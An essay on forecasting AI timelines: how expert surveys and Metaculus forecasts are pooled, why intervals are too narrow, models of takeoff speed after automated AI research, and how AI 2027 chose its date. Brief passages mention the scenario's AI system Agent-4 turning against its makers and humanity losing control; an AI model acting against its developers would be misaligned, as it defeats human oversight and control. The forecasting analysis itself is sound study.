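variance of the averaged forecast = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean dates

In the example, the first term is zero and the mean dates lie 16 years either side of 2044, so the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 16 years. It would have the same standard deviation if both experts expected 2044 and each had a standard deviation of 16 years, so the spread alone doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

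The two cases call for different responses. With the first pair, it would be worth finding out why they disagree, since one expert may know something the other doesn't. Neither expects 2044, so a plan built around the middle of the range would fit neither view. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the answers on full automation of labour. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero and many others near 100%, with fewer in between.

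One person's range reflects only their own uncertainty. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A group's range usually also reflects disagreement among its members. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated uncertainty from disagreement in the forecasts of a large panel of experts and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all its questions.

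Disagreement among respondents can also produce the early end of a range. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%, but the mean was 18% because about 15% of respondents gave 50% or more. Averaging the answers therefore gives early dates nearly twice the probability that the typical respondent gave them.

Surveys also publish intervals that measure sampling error rather than doubt or disagreement. Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around their averaged curve to show how far the average might have moved if they had sampled different researchers. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but they warn that this reflects the larger sample and does not mean that opinions had converged. With enough respondents, the interval would become very narrow even if none of them had any idea when HLMI would arrive.

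### Averaging or taking the median

The main alternative to averaging is to take the median. At each probability, the analyst sorts the respondents' dates and picks the middle one, so the headline date is the median of their median dates. Taking the middle probability for each date gives the same curve.

Taking the median of experts' forecasts discards much of their disagreement. If three experts are sure of 2028, 2035 and 2060, the average gives each date a one-third chance, while the median gives 2035 with complete certainty. Real survey answers are less extreme, but the median forecast was more concentrated than the average in every case Adamczewski plotted.

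The average is harder to interpret at late dates. Adamczewski's table of the original method's results for full automation gives a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. The 2843 date is a poor guide to what most researchers expect, because it depends on a large minority who think full automation is extremely remote or impossible. The average stays below 80% until this minority's curves begin to rise.

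Averaging the dates themselves would be far worse, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean estimate of the time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of existing was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one works with dates or with probabilities, though he has very low confidence in that choice. The better method depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks should use the median and report the spread of opinion separately. Adamczewski's own summary does this by reporting that the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, which shows the disagreement far better than a single wide interval. Someone who has to bet on a date and can't tell which researchers are right has more reason to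 use the average.

### A median with a condition attached

The experts in Murphy and colleagues' study belong to a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys them alongside superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does.

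The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% on the first question for both experts and superforecasters. On the second question, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047, and the institute's summary gives no quartiles for them.

The condition makes all these dates earlier than they would otherwise be, because it removes the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. To put it back, multiply each of the experts' probabilities by 0.8:

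| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median falls between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. The upper quartile moves from 2065 to the last third of the century, and the probability does not reach 90% before 2100. These dates are approximate, because the expert with the median probability needn't be the expert with the median date. Still, anyone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 is presenting a 40% chance as an even one.

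The condition also affects how much each panelist's opinion counts. Suppose one panelist is 99% sure of AGI this century and expects it in 2035, while another gives it a 10% chance and thinks that, if it comes, it will be around 2090. A simple median of the conditional dates counts them equally. Averaging their full forecasts instead would draw about 91% of the probability of AGI this century from the first panelist and put most of it near 2035. A sceptic's guess about a scenario he considers unlikely can therefore make the conditional median later.

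The published quartiles appear to be medians of the experts' own answers, so they mostly describe how unsure a typical panelist is. Across the panel's questions generally, each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts each make up half of the variance. If that holds here, a range that included both would have a standard deviation about 40% larger.

The milestone requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that the AI meets this standard. If an AI met the technical standard in 2040 but convinced the panel only in 2045, the milestone would be dated 2045, so a forecaster who expects such a disagreement should give a later date.

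### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, submit forecasts, and revise them at any time. The site continuously combines these forecasts into a community prediction. It has had two questions on general AI open since 2020: *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The first requires a single system to pass tests that include a text-only Turing test and a video game. The second adds physical work, such as assembling a model car from instructions.

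On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. Quartiles from a year earlier give an idea of how wide the ranges are. In July 2025, the community's middle 50% for weakly general AI ran from December 2025 to May 2030, with a median of May 2027. In August 2025, the middle 50% for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041, with a median of July 2032.

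The median for weakly general AI thus moved almost 16 months later in about a year, but much of that shift would have happened even if forecasters had not grown more sceptical. The July 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by the end of December 2025. When that date passed without an arrival, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have had to spread that 25% over later dates, which moves the median to the old 62.5th percentile. This is about halfway between the old median of May 2027 and the old 75th percentile of May 2030, so in late 2028, or a little sooner if the earlier years were more likely. Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of Metaculus pages, listed the median as April 2028 in the spring of 2026, and it has since moved to August.

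The same explanation doesn't work for the stronger question. Metaculus's median forecast in February 2025 was April 2030, and six months later it had moved back by more than two years. Forecasters had given dates before October 2026 a probability of less than 25%, so a few uneventful months could hardly account for the change. Either forecasters had become more sceptical or the group had changed, as about 240 people had joined the question in between. The median hardly moved after that. Longterm Wiki lists it as September 2032 in March 2026, one month earlier than in July 2025.

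A Metaculus range also doesn't show how much of its width comes from disagreement between forecasters. The stronger question stays open until December 2199, so people who forecast very late dates will never find out how they did.

### Intervals that are too narrow

All these procedures take people's stated uncertainty at face value, but there is good evidence that people understate it. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began in the late 1960s, students estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as a country's annual egg production, by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside those ranges roughly 40% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Psychologists now call this overprecision, and later experiments have found it in many groups. People's 90% intervals often contain the truth only about half the time.

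Those experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet. Even so, some answers in the AI surveys are suspiciously certain. More than a quarter of the respondents asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2073 said 100%. The median answer for the chance of full automation of labour within ten years was 0%. Confidence also varies with who is surveyed. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, and those at the one on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to attend such a conference.

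Averaging forecasts can partly correct for overprecision. Suppose three experts each give a ten-year-wide 80% range, centred on 2030, 2040 and 2050. If the forecasts are bell-shaped, their average has an 80% range of about 2028 to 2052. If AGI arrives in 2050, two of the experts' ranges will miss it, but the averaged range will contain it. Taking the median of the forecasts instead gives 2035 to 2045, which is no wider than each expert's own range.

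The correction works only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If all three experts had centred their ranges on 2031 because they had read the same chart, averaging would have added nothing. AI researchers do seem to respond to the same news. Their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. If each expert's range were already wide enough, adding the disagreement between experts would also make the combined range too wide.

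Another pooling method takes the geometric mean of the odds. It reacts strongly when somebody gives a tiny probability, so whether one trusts extreme answers matters a lot. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters gives 1% and 10%, and another pair gives 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

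That is an advantage if the person who gave 0.1% had good reason to, but a serious flaw if the figure reflected overprecision. The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single respondent can decide the result. Adamczewski could make it work only by capping extreme forecasts. He found that plain averaging gives roughly the same answer as the method does when every forecast below 10% is treated as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. He considers that an extreme degree of distrust, since the survey explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. It may be about right if AI researchers are overprecise in the way Alpert and Raiffa's students were.

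## How the speed of progress after automation gets its own range

Two forecasters can agree that AI will automate AI research in 2030 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow in 2031 or in 2045. To forecast when automation will happen, people extend trends in time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. But nobody has yet seen a company do its research without people, so forecasts of what happens next depend far more on theory.

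The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* started with a guess at how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from one milestone to the next. It then divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. On AXRP, Eli Lifland gave an example from memory that three years of human work at five times the normal speed takes three-fifths of a year. The uncertainties in the two numbers multiply, so if the human time could be anywhere from one to ten years and the speedup anywhere from 2 to 20 times, the answer runs from 18 days to five years. Lifland thinks the human time is the method's weakest point, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about it.

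### The returns to research

After automation, most of a company's research effort comes from AI systems running on its own chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But they find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort than the last.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, reduces this contest to r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and the next improvement comes sooner. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

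Suppose that the number of chips is fixed, that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take very different times for different values of r:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
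|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range, and 1.2 is its midpoint. They are also unsure how much software progress would initially speed up when AI takes over the research, and allow anything from 2 to 32 times the recent pace. They estimate a roughly 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years into one year.

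The 4,500-year figure assumes that a company buys no chips in all that time, which no company would do, so it is not a forecast. When r is well below 1, gains from software fade and progress slows to the rate at which computing power grows. Forecasts of takeoff speed therefore have a long tail for much the same reason as forecasts of when takeoff starts. In both cases, if the quick route fails, progress depends on how fast companies can add chips.

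Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns worsen as it nears its limits. Nobody knows where those limits are. Replying to a reader, one of the two researchers accepted that the real uncertainty is far larger than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

Lifland's group writes the same condition as M > β. When software becomes ten times as efficient, research effort grows by a factor of 10^M, and the next tenfold gain requires the stock of past research to grow by a factor of 10^β. They estimate β by simulating the history of AI since about 2012. They estimate M mostly from surveys of how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones at research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. They combine this with how quickly AI has passed through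 the human range in other fields. Lifland says hardly anyone has publicly studied how fast AI improves at research taste, although he considers it the most important input to a fast takeoff.

In these equations, any r above 1 gives infinite progress in a finite time. In the example above, with r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 28 months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the time for each cycle of AI improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If successive generations of AI took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, all of them would arrive within two years. But if training and testing a new generation always took at least a month, only a finite number could arrive by any given date. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to overwhelm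 most institutions.

### Experiments and chips

Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant in their simulation, so all the progress must come from software. This is cautious in one respect, because a real company would keep buying chips. But it also means a growing population of AI researchers must share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers and chips each account for half of research effort, doubling only the researchers raises effort by about 40%. An r of 1.2, estimated from years when staff and chips grew together, would then behave like an r of 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

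The severity of the problem depends on whether good researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Lifland expects them to, at least for a while, since someone with five times the research taste gets five times as much from each experiment. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. The cheapest remedy Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

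### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether AI research has already reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as progress that speeds up even if human staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

- how much faster software efficiency grows when research effort grows faster
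- how much research effort increases when AI gains a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points AI gains when software efficiency improves.

They set the first at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each index point must add about 15% to research effort.

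There is almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, but we can estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Going from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

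Other plausible inputs change the answer. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. An uplift of 1.4 gives 2% per point, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. But one estimate the paper cites has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the fourfold uplift, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and the loop already sustains itself.

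The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. If uplift had risen from 2 to 4 over the last four of the 16 points, for instance, each of those points would have added about 19%. So the calculation can't rule out a loop that has recently crossed the threshold. In METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

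The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of that size corresponds to a present uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from disagreement about how much AI helps researchers today, which experiments could in principle settle.

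Naam's most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of three hours. Naam grants that the tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

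This is good evidence that full automation of research is further away than the benchmarks suggest, but much weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff. A company whose AI can work alone for only 15 minutes hasn't automated its research, and r describes what happens once it has. Naam's argument from diminishing returns does bear on speed, since it concerns how much effort each further improvement takes.

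He also argues, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI progress has not yet accelerated. But according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a company could pass the point where small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper locates that point with a reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, but progress can also be fast for other reasons when it is below 1. METR's later estimate that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic therefore wouldn't settle whether the number is above 1.

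A larger problem is that both estimates measure the loop while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to think about what happens later. Older data suggest that one more index point has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly between staff, experiments and AI researchers, the effect of a point on total research effort depends on the share of the budget that goes to running AI researchers. Reaching the required 15% per point would take about half the budget if the true figure is 35%, and all of it if the figure is 16%.

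The share of research computing power used for internal coding was probably small until recently. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that growth continues for even a short time, measurements from 2025 will be a poor guide to the strength of the feedback loop.

### Short spurts and missing data

A loop that passes the test can still stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to almost nothing, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a program can easily check the results, such as making a model run faster on existing chips. Designs for better kinds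 of models are harder to check.

The acceleration could also be limited to some skills. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms while making ordinary progress at law or management, where good answers are harder to recognize. A superhuman AI researcher could then exist years before top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Forecasters who treat AI capability as a single quantity would miss this possibility and make their ranges too narrow.

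*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer, July 2026) describes a related disagreement about data. Davidson expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from far fewer examples. He knows this is possible because people do it, as when a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. An AI that could learn that efficiently would need little new data for each profession.

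Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because a lot of what people know about designing experiments or running a chip factory is only in their heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, he expects it would take months of recordings, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the material. He thinks such delays would stretch takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that his work already depends on a small number of human experts. This supports Reed's view of present methods, but Davidson argues that the methods will change.

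Lifland's median estimate is that takeoff will last two years, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it will last more than ten.

A question about acceleration by a fixed date would not reveal the range of speeds people expect after automation, because the answer also depends on when they expect automation to happen. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A low probability could come from someone who expects a slow takeoff or from someone who expects an explosive one in 2035.

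### Why the medians do not add up

Lifland's median dates for an automated coder (AC) and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was 1.25 years. A small example reproduces this mismatch. Suppose AC is 2, 4 or 10 years away, the gap to TED-AI is 0.5, 1.25 or 5 years, and every combination is equally likely. The table gives the number of years until TED-AI.

| | Gap of 0.5 years | Gap of 1.25 years | Gap of 5 years |
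|---|---|---|---|
| AC in 2 years | 2.5 | 3.25 | 7 |
| AC in 4 years | 4.5 | 5.25 | 9 |
| AC in 10 years | 10.5 | 11.25 | 15 |

The median of the nine totals is 7 years, three years after the median for AC, even though the median for AC (4 years) and the median gap (1.25 years) add up to only 5.25. In five of the nine cases, at least one of the two stages takes its longest time, so a typical total includes a delay that neither median reflects. Averages can be added, so an average of 5.3 years for AC and an average gap of 2.25 years give an average of about 7.6 years for TED-AI.

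The example assumes that an early start doesn't make a fast takeoff more likely. Lifland thinks the two are strongly correlated, because both depend on how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power and research. If AC arrives within a year, it must have needed less computing power and research than many people expected, and the remaining steps probably need less too. The slowdown in chip purchases that he expects in the 2030s would strengthen the correlation, since an early takeoff would happen while computing power was still growing quickly.

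In the extreme case, the shortest wait for AC always comes with the shortest gap, the middle with the middle, and the longest with the longest. TED-AI then takes 2.5, 5.25 or 15 years. The median total now equals the sum of the two medians, but the chance of TED-AI within three years and the chance that it takes 15 years both rise from one in nine to one in three.

The correlation may be weaker, for two reasons. AC might come early only because programs can check code automatically, which would help much less with the rest of TED-AI. Or AC might come late because AI remained unreliable on long projects after mastering nearly everything else, and solving that one problem could then bring both milestones within months of each other. Lifland's argument is strongest if the same difficulty holds back coding and everything after it.

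### From what AI can do to what it does

The milestones so far describe what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. This includes full automation of labour, which may have to wait for robots and factories as well as software. The date when machines actually do most of the work is later still.

In June 2026, Scott Alexander estimated this last delay separately on Astral Codex Ten. He measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this will take less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will take less than 10. He starts from the personal computer, which he thinks took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far.

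The delay could be much shorter if AI handled its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialist software, while a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and train the staff. Regulation is the main reason the delay might be longer, and it accounts for almost all the probability Alexander gives to a delay of more than ten years. He notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

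Current evidence is little help in deciding between these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But those firms were using AI that could not do most knowledge-work jobs, so the survey is weak evidence of how quickly they would adopt AI that could.

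Adding a third stage to the earlier example widens the range. If adoption takes 3, 10 or 20 years after TED-AI, again with equal odds and no correlation between stages, the total runs from 5.5 to 35 years, compared with 2.5 to 15 for TED-AI alone. The median total is 18 years, almost three years more than the sum of the three stages' medians.

But the stages probably aren't independent. Alexander's median estimate is four years between AI that can do most knowledge work and AI that is clearly smarter than top human geniuses in most fields. He therefore expects the second kind of AI to exist before companies have finished adopting the first. The smarter AI could speed up adoption, which would link fast takeoffs to fast adoption and widen the range at its early end. Regulators could still slow adoption after a very fast takeoff, perhaps because the takeoff had alarmed them.

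Alexander gives no 75th percentile for the delay. By then, he expects, other changes will have made the idea of gradual adoption obsolete.

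## How scenario writers choose the date of a story

A scenario writer whose story has AI automating its own research must choose when that happens, and a forecast with a long tail spans decades. The main options are the most likely date, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, a date near the early end of the range, and a date drawn at random from the forecast distribution. These dates can be years apart even when they come from the same forecast.

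### What each date tells a reader

Suppose a forecaster's median for an automated coder is four years from now, and the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm has the familiar bell shape. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With s = 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.2 of the median, between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The mode and the mean follow from the median, m:

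mode = m × e^(−s²)

mean = m × e^(s²/2)

This gives a mode of 2.1 years, a mean of 5.5 years, and a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1.4 to 11.2 years. The table compares four dates a writer could choose.

| Date of the story | Years away | Chance the milestone comes earlier | Chance it comes within six months of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 | 10% | 15% |
| Mode | 2.1 | 21% | 17% |
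| Median | 4.0 | 50% | 12% |
| Mean | 5.5 | 66% | 8% |

A story set at the mode has the best chance of being about right, but that chance is only one in six. The milestone is nearly four times as likely to come after the mode as before it, because only 21% of the probability lies before it. A story set at the median is equally likely to be too early or too late, but it is less likely to be about right. Even a story set at the 10th percentile is more likely to be about right than one set at the median, so an early date isn't necessarily far-fetched.

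A writer could also draw a date at random from the forecast. A large set of stories dated this way would reproduce the whole forecast, including its long tail, but one or two stories would show very little of it. If two writers each drew a date, more than half the time the wait in one story would be at least twice as long as in the other. Readers would think the writers disagreed unless they explained how they had chosen their dates.

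Another drawback of the mode is that it moves earlier when a forecaster becomes less sure. If the spread rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the median stays at four years, the mode falls from 2.1 years to just under one. A writer who always used the mode would then set the story more than a year earlier, without any new reason to expect AI sooner.

The most likely arrival date depends on whether one counts by year or by a longer period, such as a presidential term. Writing for Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord described Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, in which the most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median was 2030. Ord also calculated the odds by US presidential term. The next term was more likely than the current one, at 35% to 28%, even though 2028 falls in the current term.

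*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that anyone who wants a single number from a forecaster should specify in advance how they will score it or which summary they want. The median is best if the score counts the error in years, the mean if it counts the squared error, which punishes large misses more heavily, and the mode if it gives credit only for a hit. The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are the same, as *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) notes, so a forecaster who doesn't say which one they mean does no harm. AI timelines are rarely symmetric, so scenario writers need to state which summary the date of their story represents.

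### How *AI 2027* got its date

AI 2027 took its year from the median AGI forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland started the first draft in January 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median was then 2027. Lifland's own median was 2038, according to a record of their past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published two years later.

Kokotajlo's reasons were mostly intuitive. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long projects with many steps. Companies had hardly begun to scale up training for such projects, so a few more tenfold increases might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that, when extrapolated, would still challenge AI after 2027. METR had not yet published its trend in time horizons.

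The two forecasters' medians then moved closer together. Kokotajlo's moved later, to 2028, in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing for the project's timelines forecast. Lifland's had moved earlier, to 2032, by December 2024 and was 2031 when the team published the story in April 2025.

By then 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median, but the team kept the date and described it differently. In the first footnote of *AI 2027*, they and their co-authors state that their medians are somewhat later than the story and that it depicts "something like our mode". Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, explained more openly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story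 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of possible futures.

Alexander's description is compatible with the footnote, since the milestone arrives after the mode in 79% of futures in the lognormal example. But the description fits some of the team better than others. A story set in 2027 was one year ahead of Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and four years ahead of Lifland's median.

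A date between the two medians, such as 2029 or 2030, would have represented the pair better. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have taken a lot of work. Each month's events in the story depend on which models exist, how many chips each side has and who is in office, and a one-year delay would have put the crisis in the middle of a US presidential election.

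Some of the project's research shaped the story more than the rest. The team did much of the work on computing power early and put the results straight into the text, where the numbers were easy to adjust. They also wrote out several hypotheses about the AI systems' goals and used the one they found most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. Lifland described both as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, though the takeoff forecast also influenced how far apart the milestones were.

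The team had already chosen 2027, and those supplements give arguments about that date rather than a calculation that produced it. This is less of a problem because the forecasts could still have contradicted the story. The two versions of the timelines model that the team published with it gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. The supplements supported 2027 as a serious possibility, but not as the date to expect.

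### Harms's objection

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the problem in the month the story came out. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, under the heading "Mode ≠ Median", he pointed to AGI forecasts on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market, that both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. Harms admired the scenario, and his own most likely year for humanity losing control of the world was 2028.

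He objected that writers who go step by step, always choosing the most plausible next step, risk the planning fallacy. This is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that each part goes to plan.

Suppose a project has ten consecutive steps, each of which independently takes 3 months with probability 70% and 12 months with probability 30%. A writer who picks the likelier duration for every step will have the project finish in 30 months. This is the most likely single sequence of events, but it has less than a 3% chance of happening. The most likely total is 57 months, almost twice as long, because the most likely number of 12-month steps is three. The median total is also 57 months.

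"Mode" can refer to either, and the difference matters for *AI 2027*. If *AI 2027* had set its date by adding up smooth steps, that date would probably have been much too early even as a mode. It instead started from Kokotajlo's median for the date itself, so the example overstates the problem for the year in the title. The example applies better to the pace within the story, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

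Harms thought that surprises would slow AI down more than they would speed it up. He mentioned tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war started by a superpower and harsh regulation. A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but if a milestone is two years away, a breakthrough can bring it forward by two years at most, while a war could delay it by ten. This is another reason for timelines to have a long tail on the late side.

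Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. He wished the team had put the same prediction somewhere more visible than a footnote. The AI Futures Project largely conceded this in January 2026, when it acknowledged that it had not reported its earlier medians very prominently. A mode is a reasonable date for a story, but Harms was right about the presentation, because many more people see a title than a footnote.

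### How eventful to make the story

After choosing a date, the writer must decide how many surprises to include before it. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. Over two years, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%.

The quiet story, in which the event never happens, is the most likely single story but will probably be wrong, which makes the writer's choice difficult. It has a 48% chance of being right, compared with about 1.5% for a story in which the event happens once, in a particular month.

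The problem gets worse with more kinds of surprise. Suppose a war, a financial crash, a major cyberattack, a political scandal and a scientific breakthrough each have an independent 3% chance of happening in any month. A given month then has an 86% chance of containing none of them. Two years have a 97% chance of containing at least one, and contain between three and four on average, so a two-year story without any would be very unusual.

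*AI 2027* allows for a surprise without specifying one. In February 2027, AI becomes the second-highest priority of the US administration. A footnote explains that the highest is whatever crisis is happening at the time, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or an upheaval at home. This is sensible, but the unnamed crisis doesn't delay a chip shipment or distract anyone at a decisive moment, as a real one might.

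In his alternative version of 2027, Harms delayed the central danger because of an event outside the AI industry. He thought it fairly likely that by August China would at least have blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He expected the resulting shortages, along with general chaos, to make September too early for Agent-4, the AI system in the story that turns against its makers.

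Lifland thought the story was probably too calm and said the team should perhaps have "sampled more crazy things happening". Sampling is the right idea, because a writer can list possible shocks, give each a probability, and pick at random which ones happen and when. The story will then have about as many surprises as the writer expects, though nobody should expect those particular surprises.

The drawback, he said, is that every surprise gives critics something to attack, because they can rightly say that the exact bizarre event in the story is very unlikely. Harms saw the same trade-off, since a couple of strange events would have made the story's overall strangeness more realistic but its details less so.

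The role-playing exercises that informed the scenario could surprise the team. Players act as governments and companies during the development of AGI, which the game covers in four hours. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, cyberattacks happen every time, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war. Players in a short game may well act more dramatically than real governments do, so these outcomes are poor evidence of how likely a war is, but better evidence of how many different futures can follow from the same starting point.

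### Detail and plausibility

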